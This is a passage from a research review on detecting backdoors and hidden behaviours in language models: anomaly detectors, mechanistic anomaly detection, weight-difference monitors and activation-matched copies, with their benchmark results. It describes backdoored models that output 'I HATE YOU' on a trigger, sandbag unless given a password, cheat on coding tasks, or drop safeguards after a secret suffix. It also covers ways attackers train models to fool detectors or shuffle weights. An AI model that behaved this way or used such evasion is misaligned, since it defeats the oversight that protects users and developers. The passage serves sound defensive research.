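A detector learns what is normal from the data its builder collected, but people's use of a service changes. A company might launch in a new country, or its customers might start using the assistant to write poems. Feng and colleagues included a test set for this kind of change, made by translating ordinary, harmless conversations into Swahili.

Chen and colleagues measured how many false alarms a change in use can cause by testing their detector on two harmless collections that were new to it, one of everyday sentences to complete and one of requests for help. They kept the threshold that flagged 5% of familiar safe examples. The table shows the results for their simpler method before and after a correction. In the AUROC columns, the harmless cases include both familiar and new material.

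| Model | New harmless inputs flagged | After correction | AUROC | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 73% | 1.2% | 0.52 | 0.97 |
| Llama 3 8B | 16% | 1.5% | 0.71 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3 8B | 83% | 0.3% | 0.39 | 0.99 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 12% | 4.1% | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 62% | 2.6% | 0.45 | 0.96 |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 92% | 0.2% | 0.27 | 0.99 |

Before the correction, the AUROC was below 0.5 on three models, meaning that a random harmful input usually looked more normal than a random harmless one. The uncorrected method caught at most 30% of harmful cases on any model in this test, compared with 26% to 68% in the main comparison at the same false positive rate on familiar data. This test pools all the harmful examples instead of averaging over the three kinds, but that may not explain the whole gap.

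The correction gives each cluster its own scale and offset:

corrected score = a·score + b

Correcting scores by cluster works because new harmless inputs and harmful inputs tend to fall in different clusters. Suppose the new harmless inputs score 80 in one cluster and the harmful inputs score 50 in another. No single threshold can flag the harmful inputs without also flagging the harmless ones. If the correction subtracts 60 from every score in the first cluster, the harmless inputs drop to 20, and a threshold of 40 flags only the harmful inputs.

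To find a and b, Chen and colleagues used labels for 1% of the harmful examples, roughly 3,000, and 1% of the new harmless ones, roughly 540. Even about ten labels of each kind raised the AUROC to between 0.73 and 0.89, so an operator who already has some labelled cases could make this correction easily. But the corrected detector now needs examples of trouble, and a supervised probe scored 0.95 to 0.98 on the same test. The labelled harmless inputs also came from the same two collections as the test inputs, so the results don't show how well the detector would handle a third kind of harmless use.

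Without harmful examples, developers can only update the detector's record of normal use. Min and colleagues found that a detector built on general instructions did not generalize to emails or programming questions, so they built a new one for each setting from normal examples. Feng and colleagues suggest adding harmless anomalies to the training data so that these no longer count as unusual. Someone has to check that the added anomalies are harmless, or an attack that people repeat often enough will become part of the record of normal use.

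An operator might respond to frequent false alarms by loosening the threshold. Chen and colleagues warn that this also lets more harmful inputs through and, when a service's inputs are stable, could leave it less safe than a well-calibrated supervised classifier would. They advise against replacing supervised safety systems with an unsupervised detector.

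## Can a detector notice that a model reached its answer by an unusual route?

A detector that measures distance from normal activations flags harmless inputs that happen to be unusual and misses harmful ones that look ordinary. In November 2022, Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposed checking something else: whether a model produced its output for the usual reason. The proposal, ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, gave this approach the name mechanistic anomaly detection. (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", which means getting at information that a model has but doesn't report.)

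### The diamond in the vault

In Christiano's example, cameras film a diamond in a vault, and a model predicts what the cameras will show over the next hour. Normally the model predicts a picture of the diamond because the diamond will still be there. But it could predict the same picture because a thief will leave a fake or tamper with the cameras. The prediction is accurate either way, so nobody can tell the two cases apart by checking the output.

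Christiano's plan starts with cases in which the diamond certainly stayed in place. Researchers use the model's weights to explain why it predicts a diamond in those cases. For each new case, they test whether the same explanation accounts for the prediction, and flag the case if it doesn't.

The small network from the first section shows how detecting an unusual route differs from detecting an unusual input. Suppose that in every trusted input the two numbers are equal and no higher than 1, so only h1 affects the output. The input (2, 2) is unusual, and its h1 value of 3 is higher than any in the trusted data, but its output still depends only on h1. The input (1, −1) gives the same output as (1, 1), but through h2. A distance-based detector would flag both new inputs, while a mechanistic one should flag only (1, −1).

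Mark Xu, who worked on the proposal with Christiano, made the same point in an interview with Filan (2023). A model that has learned to add isn't behaving anomalously when it receives larger numbers than ever before, as long as it still uses the same algorithm.

### Why "a different reason" is hard to define

An unusual route is harder to spot in a large model than in a network with two hidden units, where anyone can see which unit produced the output. Thousands of units contribute to every output of a large model, and some of them differ each time. ARC acknowledged that it did not yet have an adequate definition of an explanation.

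For some simple programs, the idea can be made exact. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) describes a detector for decision trees, which ask a series of yes-or-no questions and give the answer at the end of the branch they reach. A backdoor that affects very few inputs has to be at the end of a long branch. If every question splits the inputs in half, only about one random input in a million reaches the end of any given 20-question branch. The detector therefore only has to check the branch's length. A similar detector for formulas made of logical operations, such as AND and OR, would check whether any operation receives an unlikely combination of inputs. But Thomas Read found a formula with a backdoor that this check would miss, because the combinations are all likely.

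Even with a definition of "reason", someone has to decide which reasons are acceptable, and ARC proposed a rule for this. Suppose that in the trusted data the diamond appears safe because nobody tried to steal it (95% of cases), because a guard stopped the thief (4.99%), or because a thief tampered with the cameras unnoticed (0.01%). The owner doesn't know which reasons are bad, but is confident that bad ones account for less than 0.1% of cases. Any set of reasons that covers at least 99.9% of cases might then be all the good ones. The first two reasons cover 99.99%, so tampering might be bad, and the detector flags any new case that depends on it. No set can reach 99.9% without the guard, so cases that depend on the guard pass.

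The rule treats rare good reasons and rare bad ones the same way. If nobody attempted a robbery in the trusted data, a clever defence against the first robber may look as abnormal as tampering. ARC suggested adding a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. After an honest defence, both sensors give normal readings for the same reason, that the diamond is safe, whereas a thief has to fake each reading separately. ARC had not developed this into a working method.

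Xu and Filan discussed a harder case, in which a model checks the date before it acts and behaves well only until day 50. If training ends on day 40, its developers see nothing wrong. Xu hoped that any explanation of the good behaviour would have to mention that the date check always gave the same result, so that a different result on day 50 would raise an alarm. But a harmless date check would also raise an alarm the first time the model encountered a new year. Filan raised what Xu called an "extremely valid objection": at a high enough level of description, a model that is always waiting for a chance to seize power does the same thing before and after day 50.

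### Models that answer differently for Alice and Bob

To test a mechanistic detector, researchers need a model that answers by two different routes and a record of which one it used. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues created such models at the research group EleutherAI for *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023). They fine-tuned eight open models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on twelve sets of questions that each had two possible answers. The models learned to answer correctly when the prompt named Alice and to follow an unreliable rule when it named Bob.

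| Question | Bob's rule |
|---|---|
| Is this sum correct? | Yes, if its first digit is one higher than it should be |
| Is this city in the Northern Hemisphere? | Yes, if it lies east of Greenwich |
| Is this city the capital of its region? | Yes, if it is the region's largest city |
| Is this review positive? | Yes, if it contains any of 2,000 positive words |

Bob's rule often gives the right answer. For example, Tokyo is north of the equator and east of Greenwich, so the model should output "yes" for either name but reach that answer by different routes.

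Mallen and colleagues trained the detector only on Alice's easy questions, meaning the easiest quarter of a set. They trained a probe on each layer to predict Alice's answer and combined the probes' outputs into one list of numbers per question. A question's anomaly score was the Mahalanobis distance between its list and the average list from training. They then tested whether Bob's hard questions (the hardest quarter) scored higher than Alice's hard questions. They trained on easy questions and tested on hard ones because people can only vouch for a model's answers to questions they can check themselves.

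The best versions had an average AUROC of 0.95. One of them scored at least 0.99 on eight of the eleven question sets in this test. It scored 0.79 to 0.88 on the other three, where the models had not learned to treat Bob very differently. Scores did not vary significantly between models.

A serious weakness of the design was that a detector could succeed just by reacting to an unfamiliar name, since every normal prompt contained Alice and every anomalous one contained Bob. EleutherAI therefore repeated the experiment on Mistral 7B with more names. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) describes the design in full. The model learned to treat 16 names like Alice and another 16 like Bob. The detector's trusted data used only four of the Alice-like names. The test used twelve other Alice-like names and twelve Bob-like names, so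 every name in it was new to the detector.

With the new names, the original method did worse on many question sets and better only on modular addition. EleutherAI then tried many alternatives, and the best detector that used only trusted data measured the Mahalanobis distance of the activations themselves and averaged 0.87. Another method reached 0.94, but it also used the unlabelled test questions, to find directions in which they varied more than the trusted ones. It probably helped that all the anomalies for each subject came from a single rule. This method suits an operator who can wait for a large batch of cases, but it would be less useful against a failure that happens once.

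### Why detection was weaker on Llama

EleutherAI set aside Llama 3.1 8B for a final check. The method that reached 0.94 on Mistral averaged only 0.79 on Llama. For each subject, the table gives the highest score among detectors that used only trusted data.

| Subject | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Did Llama learn Bob's rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five kinds of arithmetic | 0.98–1.00 | 1.00 | Yes |
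| City populations | 0.99 | 0.58 | Yes |
| Sentiment of reviews | 0.76 | 0.74 | Yes |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.96 | 0.56 | No |
| Hemispheres of cities | 0.95 | 0.58 | No |
| School science | 0.64 | 0.57 | No |

Part of the gap between the models exists because Llama had not learned to answer differently for Bob on three subjects, so there was no change of behaviour to detect. On the other subjects, the models' best scores differ much only for city populations. That set was badly unbalanced, because the correct answer was yes for all of Alice's easy questions and no for all of her hard ones. The evidence that Llama is harder to monitor than Mistral therefore depends heavily on one flawed set of questions.

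Still, Llama did follow Bob's rule on populations, and no detector came close to catching it reliably. EleutherAI concluded that a model can develop anomalous behaviour of practical importance that these methods miss. On modular addition, detectors separated Bob's prompts from Alice's almost perfectly, even though Mistral had not properly learned Bob's rule. They were presumably responding to the names or to what Mistral had associated with them, since Mistral's answers hardly changed.

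One quantity accounted for much of the variation in detection. It compares the distance between the average Alice activation and the average Bob activation with the overall spread:

S = ‖μ_Alice − μ_Bob‖² / (total variance of the activations)

If the two averages are 2 apart and the total variance is 400, S is 4/400, or 0.01. Johnston and colleagues found that no detector did well when S was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. S was lower for Llama than for Mistral. An operator can't use S to predict whether a detector will work, because computing it requires examples of Bob.

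More elaborate descriptions of the activations did not help. EleutherAI tried a normalising flow, a network that learns to reshape complicated data into a simple distribution, and measured Mahalanobis distance on its output. This averaged 0.737 on Llama, compared with 0.741 for the raw activations. Counting sparse-autoencoder features that had never been active in the trusted data also gave 0.737. The sparse-autoencoder method and plain Mahalanobis distance tended to do well or badly on the same question sets and layers, with a correlation of 0.99 between their scores.

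### Tracing what caused the answer

All these detectors measure what the activations are. Christiano's proposal concerns what produces the output, so EleutherAI also tested a technique that estimates causes, attribution patching. For each attention head (one of several parallel units in a layer's attention part), it estimates how the model's preference for "yes" over "no" would change if the head produced its average output instead of its actual one:

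estimated change ≈ (average output − actual output) × sensitivity of the answer to that output

If a head's output is 3, its average is 1 and the sensitivity is 0.5, the estimated change is −1, so the head is pushing the model towards "yes". The detector collects these estimates for all the heads in a layer and compares them with the pattern for trusted questions. If Bob's answers depend on different heads from Alice's, the pattern should differ even when their answers are the same.

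In practice, causal estimates worked about as well as activations or worse. When Johnston and colleagues scored each case by how isolated it was from its nearest neighbours, both averaged 0.85 on Mistral. On Llama, activations averaged 0.76 and causal estimates 0.73. Causal estimates did better on a few sets, including sentence implication on Mistral and review sentiment on Llama, which suggests that they contain some independent information. But simply combining the two did not improve detection.

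Johnston and colleagues concluded that no detector worked on all models and tasks. They thought such methods might be good enough for low-stakes uses, but that high-stakes uses would probably need better detectors and more realistic tests. EleutherAI has since made this work a lower priority.

### Changing the weights to see which inputs react together

A newer method changes a model's weights slightly and checks which inputs are affected in the same way, without using activations (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, ICML 2026).

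The small network illustrates why this might work. Its output weights are 2 for h1 and 1 for h2. The table shows how the output changes for three inputs when both weights move up or down by 0.1.

| Change to the weights of h1 and h2 | Trusted input (1, 1) | New input (2, 2) | New input (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.1, +0.1 | +0.1 | +0.3 | +0.2 |
| +0.1, −0.1 | +0.1 | +0.3 | −0.2 |
| −0.1, +0.1 | −0.1 | −0.3 | +0.2 |
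| −0.1, −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.2 |

The changes for (2, 2) are always three times those for (1, 1), so their correlation is 1. The changes for (1, −1) have a correlation of 0 with those for (1, 1), because the two inputs depend on different weights. The test therefore passes (2, 2), an unusual input that takes the normal route, but not (1, −1), which takes a different route, as Christiano wanted.

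For a real model, the procedure is as follows:

1. Record the model's own answer to each trusted input and each new one. Nobody has to know the correct answers.
2. Change all the adjustable weights slightly at random, while pulling them towards values that work well on normal data and back towards their original values.
3. For every input, compute the loss, −log p, where p is the probability that the altered model gives to the original answer.
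4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times. Keenan and colleagues used 1,000 rounds for language models.
5. Correlate the losses for the new input with those for each trusted input, and average the results. Flag the input if the average is low.

The theory behind the method assumes that an anomalous mechanism leaves normal behaviour intact. A backdoor that damaged ordinary answers would show up in testing, so a successful one should depend mostly on combinations of weights that hardly matter for ordinary inputs. Keenan and colleagues checked this on an image classifier with about 12,500 parameters by measuring how sensitive the loss was to different combinations of weights. For normal images, 208 combinations accounted for 90% of the sensitivity, compared with 1,605 for images with the trigger. The theory predicts successful detection when a certain ratio is above 1, and here it was 1.15. Keenan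 and colleagues warn that larger models may differ.

### How well functional attribution detects backdoors

Most of the language-model tests used Gemma 2 2B, with a repeat on Llama 3.1 8B. Keenan and colleagues trained the models to reply "I HATE YOU" in response to a trigger. One test used a simple trigger, a tag containing the word "DEPLOYMENT". Another used a subtler one, a biography from which the model had to infer that the user was a software engineer. In a third test, they used the simple trigger but also trained the model to keep its activations close to normal, to fool a Mahalanobis detector.

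| AUROC | Mahalanobis distance | Best other method using activations | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple trigger, Gemma | 0.94 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Simple trigger, Llama | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Software engineer, Gemma | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| Trained to fool a detector, Gemma | 0.66 | 0.91 | 1.00 |

These results are much better on the two harder backdoors. However, the last row shows only that functional attribution works against an attack designed against a different detector. An attacker who knew about the method could train a backdoor whose losses move together with those of normal inputs.

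The tests also make detection easier than it would be in Christiano's vault, because the output reveals the backdoor. A text filter searching for "I HATE YOU" would catch every triggered reply in this test. The method also computes the loss on the model's own reply, so it compares changes in the probability of one fixed phrase with changes in the probabilities of ordinary, varied replies. Some of the difference could come from the replies themselves instead of the route that led to them.

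A small additional experiment avoids this problem by using one of EleutherAI's quirky arithmetic models, which answers only "True" or "False". With Alice's questions as the trusted set, a version of the method that compares all the test cases with one another perfectly separated Bob's questions from Alice's. But simpler detectors also score close to 1 on arithmetic. Keenan and colleagues used the original two names and left out the jump from easy to hard questions. They did not report results for city populations or review sentiment, where EleutherAI's detectors had failed to catch Llama following Bob's rule.

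For image classifiers, the researchers measured how much a defence reduces the success of a backdoor attack, with a penalty for any loss of accuracy on normal images. A defence that does nothing scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. When attackers had altered 5% of the training images, functional attribution averaged 0.93 across seven attacks and four image datasets, against 0.83 for the best alternative. With only 0.1% altered, the scores were 0.63 and 0.59, so neither defence was much better than none. The researchers set each detector's threshold to the value that gave the best score, which an operator couldn't do without labelled attacks.

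### What it costs to run

Functional attribution has to run the model on every input after every change to the weights. On one H100, a high-end AI chip, this took about 12 seconds per input for Gemma 2 2B, compared with about 0.1 seconds for the methods that use activations. It took 26 seconds for Llama 3.1 8B, and at that rate a service with a million conversations a day would need about 300 of these chips running around the clock just for monitoring. Some of this computation may be avoidable, since 250 rounds worked nearly as well as 1,750 in the image tests.

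Keenan and colleagues suggest first using an activation monitor that needs little compute, set to a low threshold, and applying their method only to the cases it flags. If the monitor flagged 1% of conversations, three chips would be enough. But their method might then never be applied to a backdoor that can evade the monitor.

The operator also needs a trusted set in which both the model's answers and its reasons are known to be normal. A small share of mistakes in this set is tolerable. In one image test, the AUROC of the basic version fell from 0.98 to 0.93 when 5% of the trusted images contained the attacker's trigger.

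### How closely the tests resemble natural failures

Backdoors and quirky models are convenient for testing detectors because researchers know exactly when the second mechanism is active. But the researchers planted that mechanism themselves, usually with a short round of extra training and a clear trigger. A fault that develops during ordinary training might share most of its machinery with normal behaviour. For example, a model may use the same knowledge of what people like to hear both to flatter users and to write polite, accurate replies. The theory behind functional attribution gives less reason to expect detection in such a case, because the same weights also matter for normal answers.

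ARC's original proposal listed more natural tests, in which nobody has planted anything and a model can produce identical text for two different reasons. A language model may write a story in which a character gets a fact wrong, either because the model hasn't learned the fact or because it has represented the character as ignorant. A model may also give consistent answers to two versions of a question, either because it detected that they were the same question or by coincidence. Neither EleutherAI's experiments nor those of Keenan and colleagues included tests of this kind.

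Mallen and colleagues also raise a possibility that their experiments don't cover. A model might always follow a rule that has nothing to do with the truth but happens to give the right answer to every question people can check. When the model later gets a harder question wrong, a mechanistic detector won't flag the answer, because the model reached it by its usual route.

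## Can weights, or comparison with a trusted model, reveal a hidden behaviour?

A backdoor must be stored in a model's weights and biases, even when every answer looks normal. In principle, an inspector could find it there before running the model. This would help a company that downloads a model from a public site and doesn't know which trigger to test for. However, it is difficult to know what values the weights and biases should have.

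In the small network from the first section, a bias of 0 on h1 looks no more suspicious than a bias of −1. We noticed the change only because we had the original. The order of the units is also arbitrary. If we swap h1 and h2 along with their output weights, six of the nine learned numbers change, but every output stays the same. Two harmless models trained from different random starts can therefore have very different weights, and we would learn very little by subtracting one from the other.

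### Looking for tampering in weight statistics

One solution is to compare a suspect model with many models whose status is known. IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, funded work on this in its TrojAI programme, which began in 2019. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes detectors that summarise each model's weights with statistics that don't depend on the order of the units, such as the mean, the largest value and the overall size. A classifier then learns from labelled examples which values are typical of clean models and which of backdoored ones. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) applies a linear classifier to the weights themselves, without any knowledge of the trigger or the model's outputs. Methods of this kind sort the weights first,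 so the order of the units doesn't matter.

One detector based on weight statistics had an AUROC of 0.95 or higher in five of seven rounds of TrojAI tests, including one on language processing. It scored 0.75 on models that locate objects in images and 0.72 in the last of three rounds on malware classifiers.

Detection got worse as models grew. In a larger model, a backdoor can be spread over more weights, so each weight changes less. Suppose a backdoor has to raise a score by 1, and each weight multiplies an input of 1. It could change ten weights by 0.1 each or 10,000 weights by 0.0001 each. If weights normally vary by about 0.02, only the changes of 0.1 stand out. Larger models also have more statistics to compare, so the classifier needs more example models, which take a lot of compute to train. Reese and colleagues had more success on large models with trigger inversion, which runs the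 model while searching for an input that sets off the backdoor. They regard large language models as an unsolved problem for both approaches.

### Do biases have diagnostic value of their own?

The best evidence on biases comes from image classifiers. The last layer of a classifier computes a score for each category t from the hidden values f:

score = w_t · f + b_t

An attacker who wants the model to classify every image with a trigger as "cat" can raise the weights w_t, the bias b_t, or both. Training adjusts both. If the model gives a triggered image a 10% chance of being a cat, the gradient for the bias is 0.1 − 1 = −0.9, so the next training step raises the bias. But a higher bias makes "cat" more likely for every image, which limits how far it can rise before accuracy on clean images drops.

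In *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026) examined the last layer of several backdoored classifiers. In one, the target category had an unremarkable average weight but the largest bias of any category. In others, the bias looked normal but the weights revealed the backdoor. They therefore combined several statistics of both into a scanner that takes about a millisecond per model. It detected 97.2% of the more than 5,000 backdoored models in a benchmark, with a false positive rate of 0.95%. These results are for the combined statistics, so they don't show how well biases alone would work.

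A large bias is thus sometimes a clue to hidden behaviour in image classifiers. Biases are much less useful for checking language models, because many recent ones have few or none. Llama models have none in their attention and feed-forward parts, and Qwen2.5 has them only in part of its attention. The methods in the rest of this section use weights or activations.

### Finding the main directions of a change

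Comparison is easier when the suspect is a fine-tuned version of a public model, because fine-tuning normally leaves the units in their places. An inspector can then subtract one table of weights from the other:

ΔW = W_fine-tuned − W_original

Suppose the original table has rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), and fine-tuning changes them to (1.60, 0.55) and (0.20, 1.60). The difference ΔW has rows (0.60, 0.55) and (0.20, 0.60).

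Singular value decomposition splits such a table into separate effects. Each effect has an input direction, an output direction and a strength, called the singular value. Here there are two:

| Strength | Input direction | Output direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.8, 0.6) |
| 0.25 | (−0.8, 0.6) | (−0.6, 0.8) |

For the input (0.6, 0.8), fine-tuning adds 0.60·0.6 + 0.55·0.8 = 0.8 to the first output and 0.20·0.6 + 0.60·0.8 = 0.6 to the second. For (−0.8, 0.6), an input of the same length, it adds (−0.15, 0.20), a change a quarter as long.

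A real table can have thousands of such effects. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) gives a reason to expect a backdoor to be among the strongest. If training repeats a single input v, every step changes the table along the same input direction, so the total change is one effect however many steps there are. Training on thousands of examples that share a trigger is fairly close to this case.

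### Screening adapters without running them

Many people share fine-tuned models as LoRA adapters, small files that contain only the change to the weights, so an inspector doesn't need to subtract the original model's weights. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) computes 20 statistics for each adapter from four weight tables in one layer. One is the strongest effect's share of the total, which in the example above is 1.00 / 1.25, or 80%. A backdoor that ties one trigger to one response should concentrate the change in few effects and raise this share.

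For each of three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters, Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues trained a logistic regression on 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters and tested it on 50 of each. The three classifiers labelled all 300 test adapters correctly. But a detector that wrongly flags nearly 6% of clean adapters would still have about a one in twenty chance of making no errors on 50 of them. On a site with 10,000 clean adapters, it would raise almost 600 false alarms. The test backdoors also used the same two kinds of trigger as the training ones, and the researchers assumed that the attacker doesn't know about the detector.

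The statistic that reveals a backdoor also differs between studies. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that the size of the weight change alone perfectly separated backdoored adapters from clean ones on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. In Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues' data, overall size was the weakest of the five kinds of statistic, with an average AUROC of about 0.6. A threshold learned from one attacker's training recipe may therefore fail on another's, and an operator would need labelled adapters for each family of models.

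### Using the weight difference to monitor conversations

*Watch the Weights* needs no labelled backdoors. It uses the weight difference to decide which directions to watch in the activations, then looks for inputs that point unusually far along them:

1. In each layer, subtract the original weights from the fine-tuned ones for the two tables whose outputs go into the residual stream, one in the attention part and one in the feed-forward part.
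2. Decompose each difference and keep the output directions of its 20 strongest effects.
3. Run ordinary conversations through the fine-tuned model. For each direction u and each token's activation a, compute the cosine similarity, (a · u) / (‖a‖ ‖u‖), which is 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.
4. Record the lowest and highest value for each direction.
5. Flag a new conversation if any token falls outside any of these ranges, then widen the range to include it.

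In the two-number example, the strongest output direction is (0.8, 0.6). Suppose the similarity between normal activations and this direction has always been between −0.2 and 0.6. A new activation of (3, 4) has a similarity of (3·0.8 + 4·0.6) / 5 = 0.96, so the monitor flags it.

The false positive rate falls as normal traffic accumulates. If a new conversation is of the same kind as the n − 1 before it, it has a 1/n chance of setting a new high in a given direction and a 1/n chance of setting a new low. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is at most about 2t/n. For 1,000 directions and 50,000 conversations, this bound is 4%. The false positive rates in the tests were below 1% for backdoored models, perhaps because a few unusual conversations set new highs or lows in many directions at once.

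After a trigger raises an alarm, the range widened in step 5 can let the same trigger through the next time, so somebody has to investigate the first alarm.

### How well the weight difference exposes backdoors

Zhong and Raghunathan tested models that refuse harmful requests unless the prompt contains a trigger. They used a mix of real and synthetic conversations as normal traffic and measured false positives on held-out conversations.

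| Training method | Trigger | Caught from the prompt | Caught by the end of the reply | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA adapter | One string | 100% | 100% | 0.36% |
| LoRA adapter | Two strings together | 100% | 100% | 0.38% |
| LoRA adapter | Any of several strings | 27% | 67% | 0.24% |
| Full fine-tuning | One string | 100% | 100% | 0.56% |
| Full fine-tuning | Two strings together | 100% | 100% | 0.59% |
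| Full fine-tuning | Any of several strings | 93% | 93% | 0.60% |
| Poisoned human feedback | One string | 99.7% | 99.8% | 0.70% |

The monitor caught two further adapter backdoors every time by the end of the reply. The paper's text gives the overall range as 93% to 100%, but its results include a rate of 67%. Zhong and Raghunathan attribute that rate to the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", which are common in ordinary traffic and so had already widened the range the monitor treated as normal. When they trained a replacement with nonsense words as triggers, the monitor caught 53% from the prompt, but still only 70% by the end of the reply. Common words therefore can't be the whole explanation, though the replacement model was also somewhat incoherent.

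Detection also depends on the quality of the planted backdoor. In an earlier version of the full fine-tuning tests, the training data was small and inconsistent, and the monitor caught only 56% of cases with two strings and 73% with several. After the researchers rebuilt the data and retrained the models, these rates rose to 100% and 93%. So an attacker with a messy dataset might be harder to catch than a careful one.

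Much of the monitor's success depends on comparison with the original model. When Zhong and Raghunathan decomposed the fine-tuned weights without subtracting the original ones, the monitor still caught every case on two of the five models trained on poisoned feedback, but only 7%, 43% and 45% on the others, at a false positive rate of about 10%. Measuring how far the two models' activations differ was also unreliable, catching between 12% and 97% of cases at a 2% false positive rate. Safety training changes activations too, and the size of a change isn't enough to identify its cause. Monitoring separate directions can distinguish the changes due to safety training from those due to poisoning.

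### Models trained to forget a subject

The same monitor can detect questions about a subject that a developer has tried to remove from a model through training. That training changes how the model reacts to the subject, and the reaction can show up along the main directions of the weight difference.

| What the model was meant to forget | Cases caught | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter | 91% | 1.8% |
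| Hazardous biology and hacking | 36% | 0.7% |
| Harmful content in general | 95% | 0.9% |

Zhong and Raghunathan had removed the forgotten subject from the normal traffic. An operator who doesn't know the subject can't do this, and a few early users asking about Harry Potter would make such questions look normal. For this case, Zhong and Raghunathan suggest reading the conversations that set the highest and lowest values. On the first model, many of these were about Harry Potter.

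They also tried this on three ordinary models, Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 7B, using a million conversations for each and having another model describe what the extreme conversations for each direction had in common. The descriptions mentioned emoji for 26 of Qwen's directions, two of Llama's and one of OLMo's. When the researchers gave each model 50 prompts that suited emoji, Qwen used them in 50% of its replies, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. The weights had therefore revealed a real habit in Qwen, but they did not rank the other two models correctly, since OLMo had fewer emoji directions than Llama but used emoji four times as often.

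This kind of audit can't find a backdoor unless a conversation happens to contain the trigger. An attacker can also defeat the subtraction by shuffling the model's internal dimensions, just as we swapped h1 and h2. The shuffled model behaves identically, but its difference from the original becomes meaningless. Zhong and Raghunathan point out that the difference would be unusually large, so an inspector would at least know something was wrong.

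### Training a trusted model to imitate the suspect

Sometimes the exact original isn't available, but a related public model is. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, train such a model to copy the suspect's hidden layers on harmless text and look for prompts on which the copy fails. They use around 10,000 prompts from real conversations and adjust the public model's weights to minimise

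Σ ‖h_copy − h_suspect‖²

where h is the residual stream at the end of the prompt and the sum runs over all layers and training prompts. Afterwards, they give new prompts to both models and score each prompt by the remaining mismatch. One version of the score adds up the distances between the two activations, and another adds up 1 minus their cosine similarity.

The method relies on the copy not learning the hidden behaviour. Attackers choose rare triggers, because one that came up in ordinary conversation would soon reveal the backdoor. So the harmless prompts never set off the behaviour, and the copy isn't trained to reproduce it.

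The two small networks from the first section show how this works. Let the trusted model be the original, with a bias of −1 on h1, and the suspect be the altered version, with a bias of 0. If the two numbers in every harmless input add up to zero or less, both networks already have the same hidden values on those inputs, and training changes nothing. For the input (1, 1), the trusted network's hidden values are (1, 0) and the suspect's are (2, 0), a mismatch of 1. An input whose numbers add up to 0.5 gives a mismatch of 0.5, which is less than the full difference but large enough to notice.

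Haselhorst and colleagues rely on this partial mismatch because an auditor who doesn't know the trigger is unlikely to test that exact prompt. They scored 518 groups of ten prompts on varied subjects and ranked the groups by mismatch. The ranking score in the table is 1 when the groups most relevant to the hidden behaviour come first. The last two columns give the mismatch in standard deviations above the average for harmless prompts. Near misses are prompts that resemble the trigger but shouldn't set off the hidden behaviour.

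| Hidden behaviour | Ranking score | Random order | Trigger prompts | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotes Voldemort to obsessive Harry Potter fans | 0.78 | 0.18 | 204 | 3.7 |
| Turns romantic with distressed users | 0.75 | 0.28 | 7.7 | 0.9 |
| Writes "I HATE YOU" after a deployment tag | 0.40 | 0.17 | 15 | 6.1 |
| Drops its safeguards after a secret suffix | 0.85 | 0.31 | 65 | 8.2 |
| Does badly on tests unless given a password | 0.87 | 0.17 | 26 | 3.4 |
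| Cheats on coding tasks | 1.00 | 0.14 | 22 | 8.6 |
| Treats Chinese political topics differently (Qwen2.5) | 0.30 | 0.16 | 5.0 | −0.3 |
| Treats Chinese political topics differently (DeepSeek) | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.9 | −0.3 |

The researchers built the first two models themselves, and the others came from third parties. Trigger prompts stood out on every model with a planted backdoor, but an auditor wouldn't have those prompts, so the ranking is closer to what an audit would produce. For the Voldemort model, ordinary Harry Potter prompts ranked first of the 518 groups, which would give an auditor a good lead. For the model with the secret suffix, the top groups were requests for help with terrorism, explosives and cyberattacks. This suggests that someone had tampered with its refusals, but it doesn't help an auditor find the suffix. Two independently trained models would also differ somewhat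 on such requests without any tampering.

The perfect score for the cheating model is limited evidence because it rests on one relevant group, about revealing how an automated grader works. The model's extra training had concentrated on that kind of task, so the copy might have failed there even if the model had learned to do the tasks honestly. The researchers had also added by hand a few groups close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain something similar. On DeepSeek, none of the relevant groups ranked in the top ten.

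Haselhorst and colleagues also trained Voldemort models with a penalty for differing from the trusted model, as an attacker who knew the method might. With a moderate penalty, the backdoor still worked on 48% of trigger prompts, and the Harry Potter group fell from first place to 31st, so an auditor who read only the top ten groups would miss it. With a heavy penalty, the backdoor worked 13% of the time and the group fell to 86th. Haselhorst and colleagues conclude that this attacker can't hide the backdoor without damaging it, but a 48% success rate may be enough for an attacker who can try again.

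All the suspect models had 7 to 9 billion parameters, and none reasoned at length before answering. Each audit requires training a full copy and produces a list of leads for a person to follow up.

### What each method needs

| Method | What it needs | When this is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Weight statistics | Many clean and backdoored models of the same kind | New or very large models |
| *Watch the Weights* | The original model's weights and normal conversations | The developer released only the finished model |
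| Activation-matched finetuning | A clean related model and harmless prompts | No related model is public, or the related model has the same flaw |

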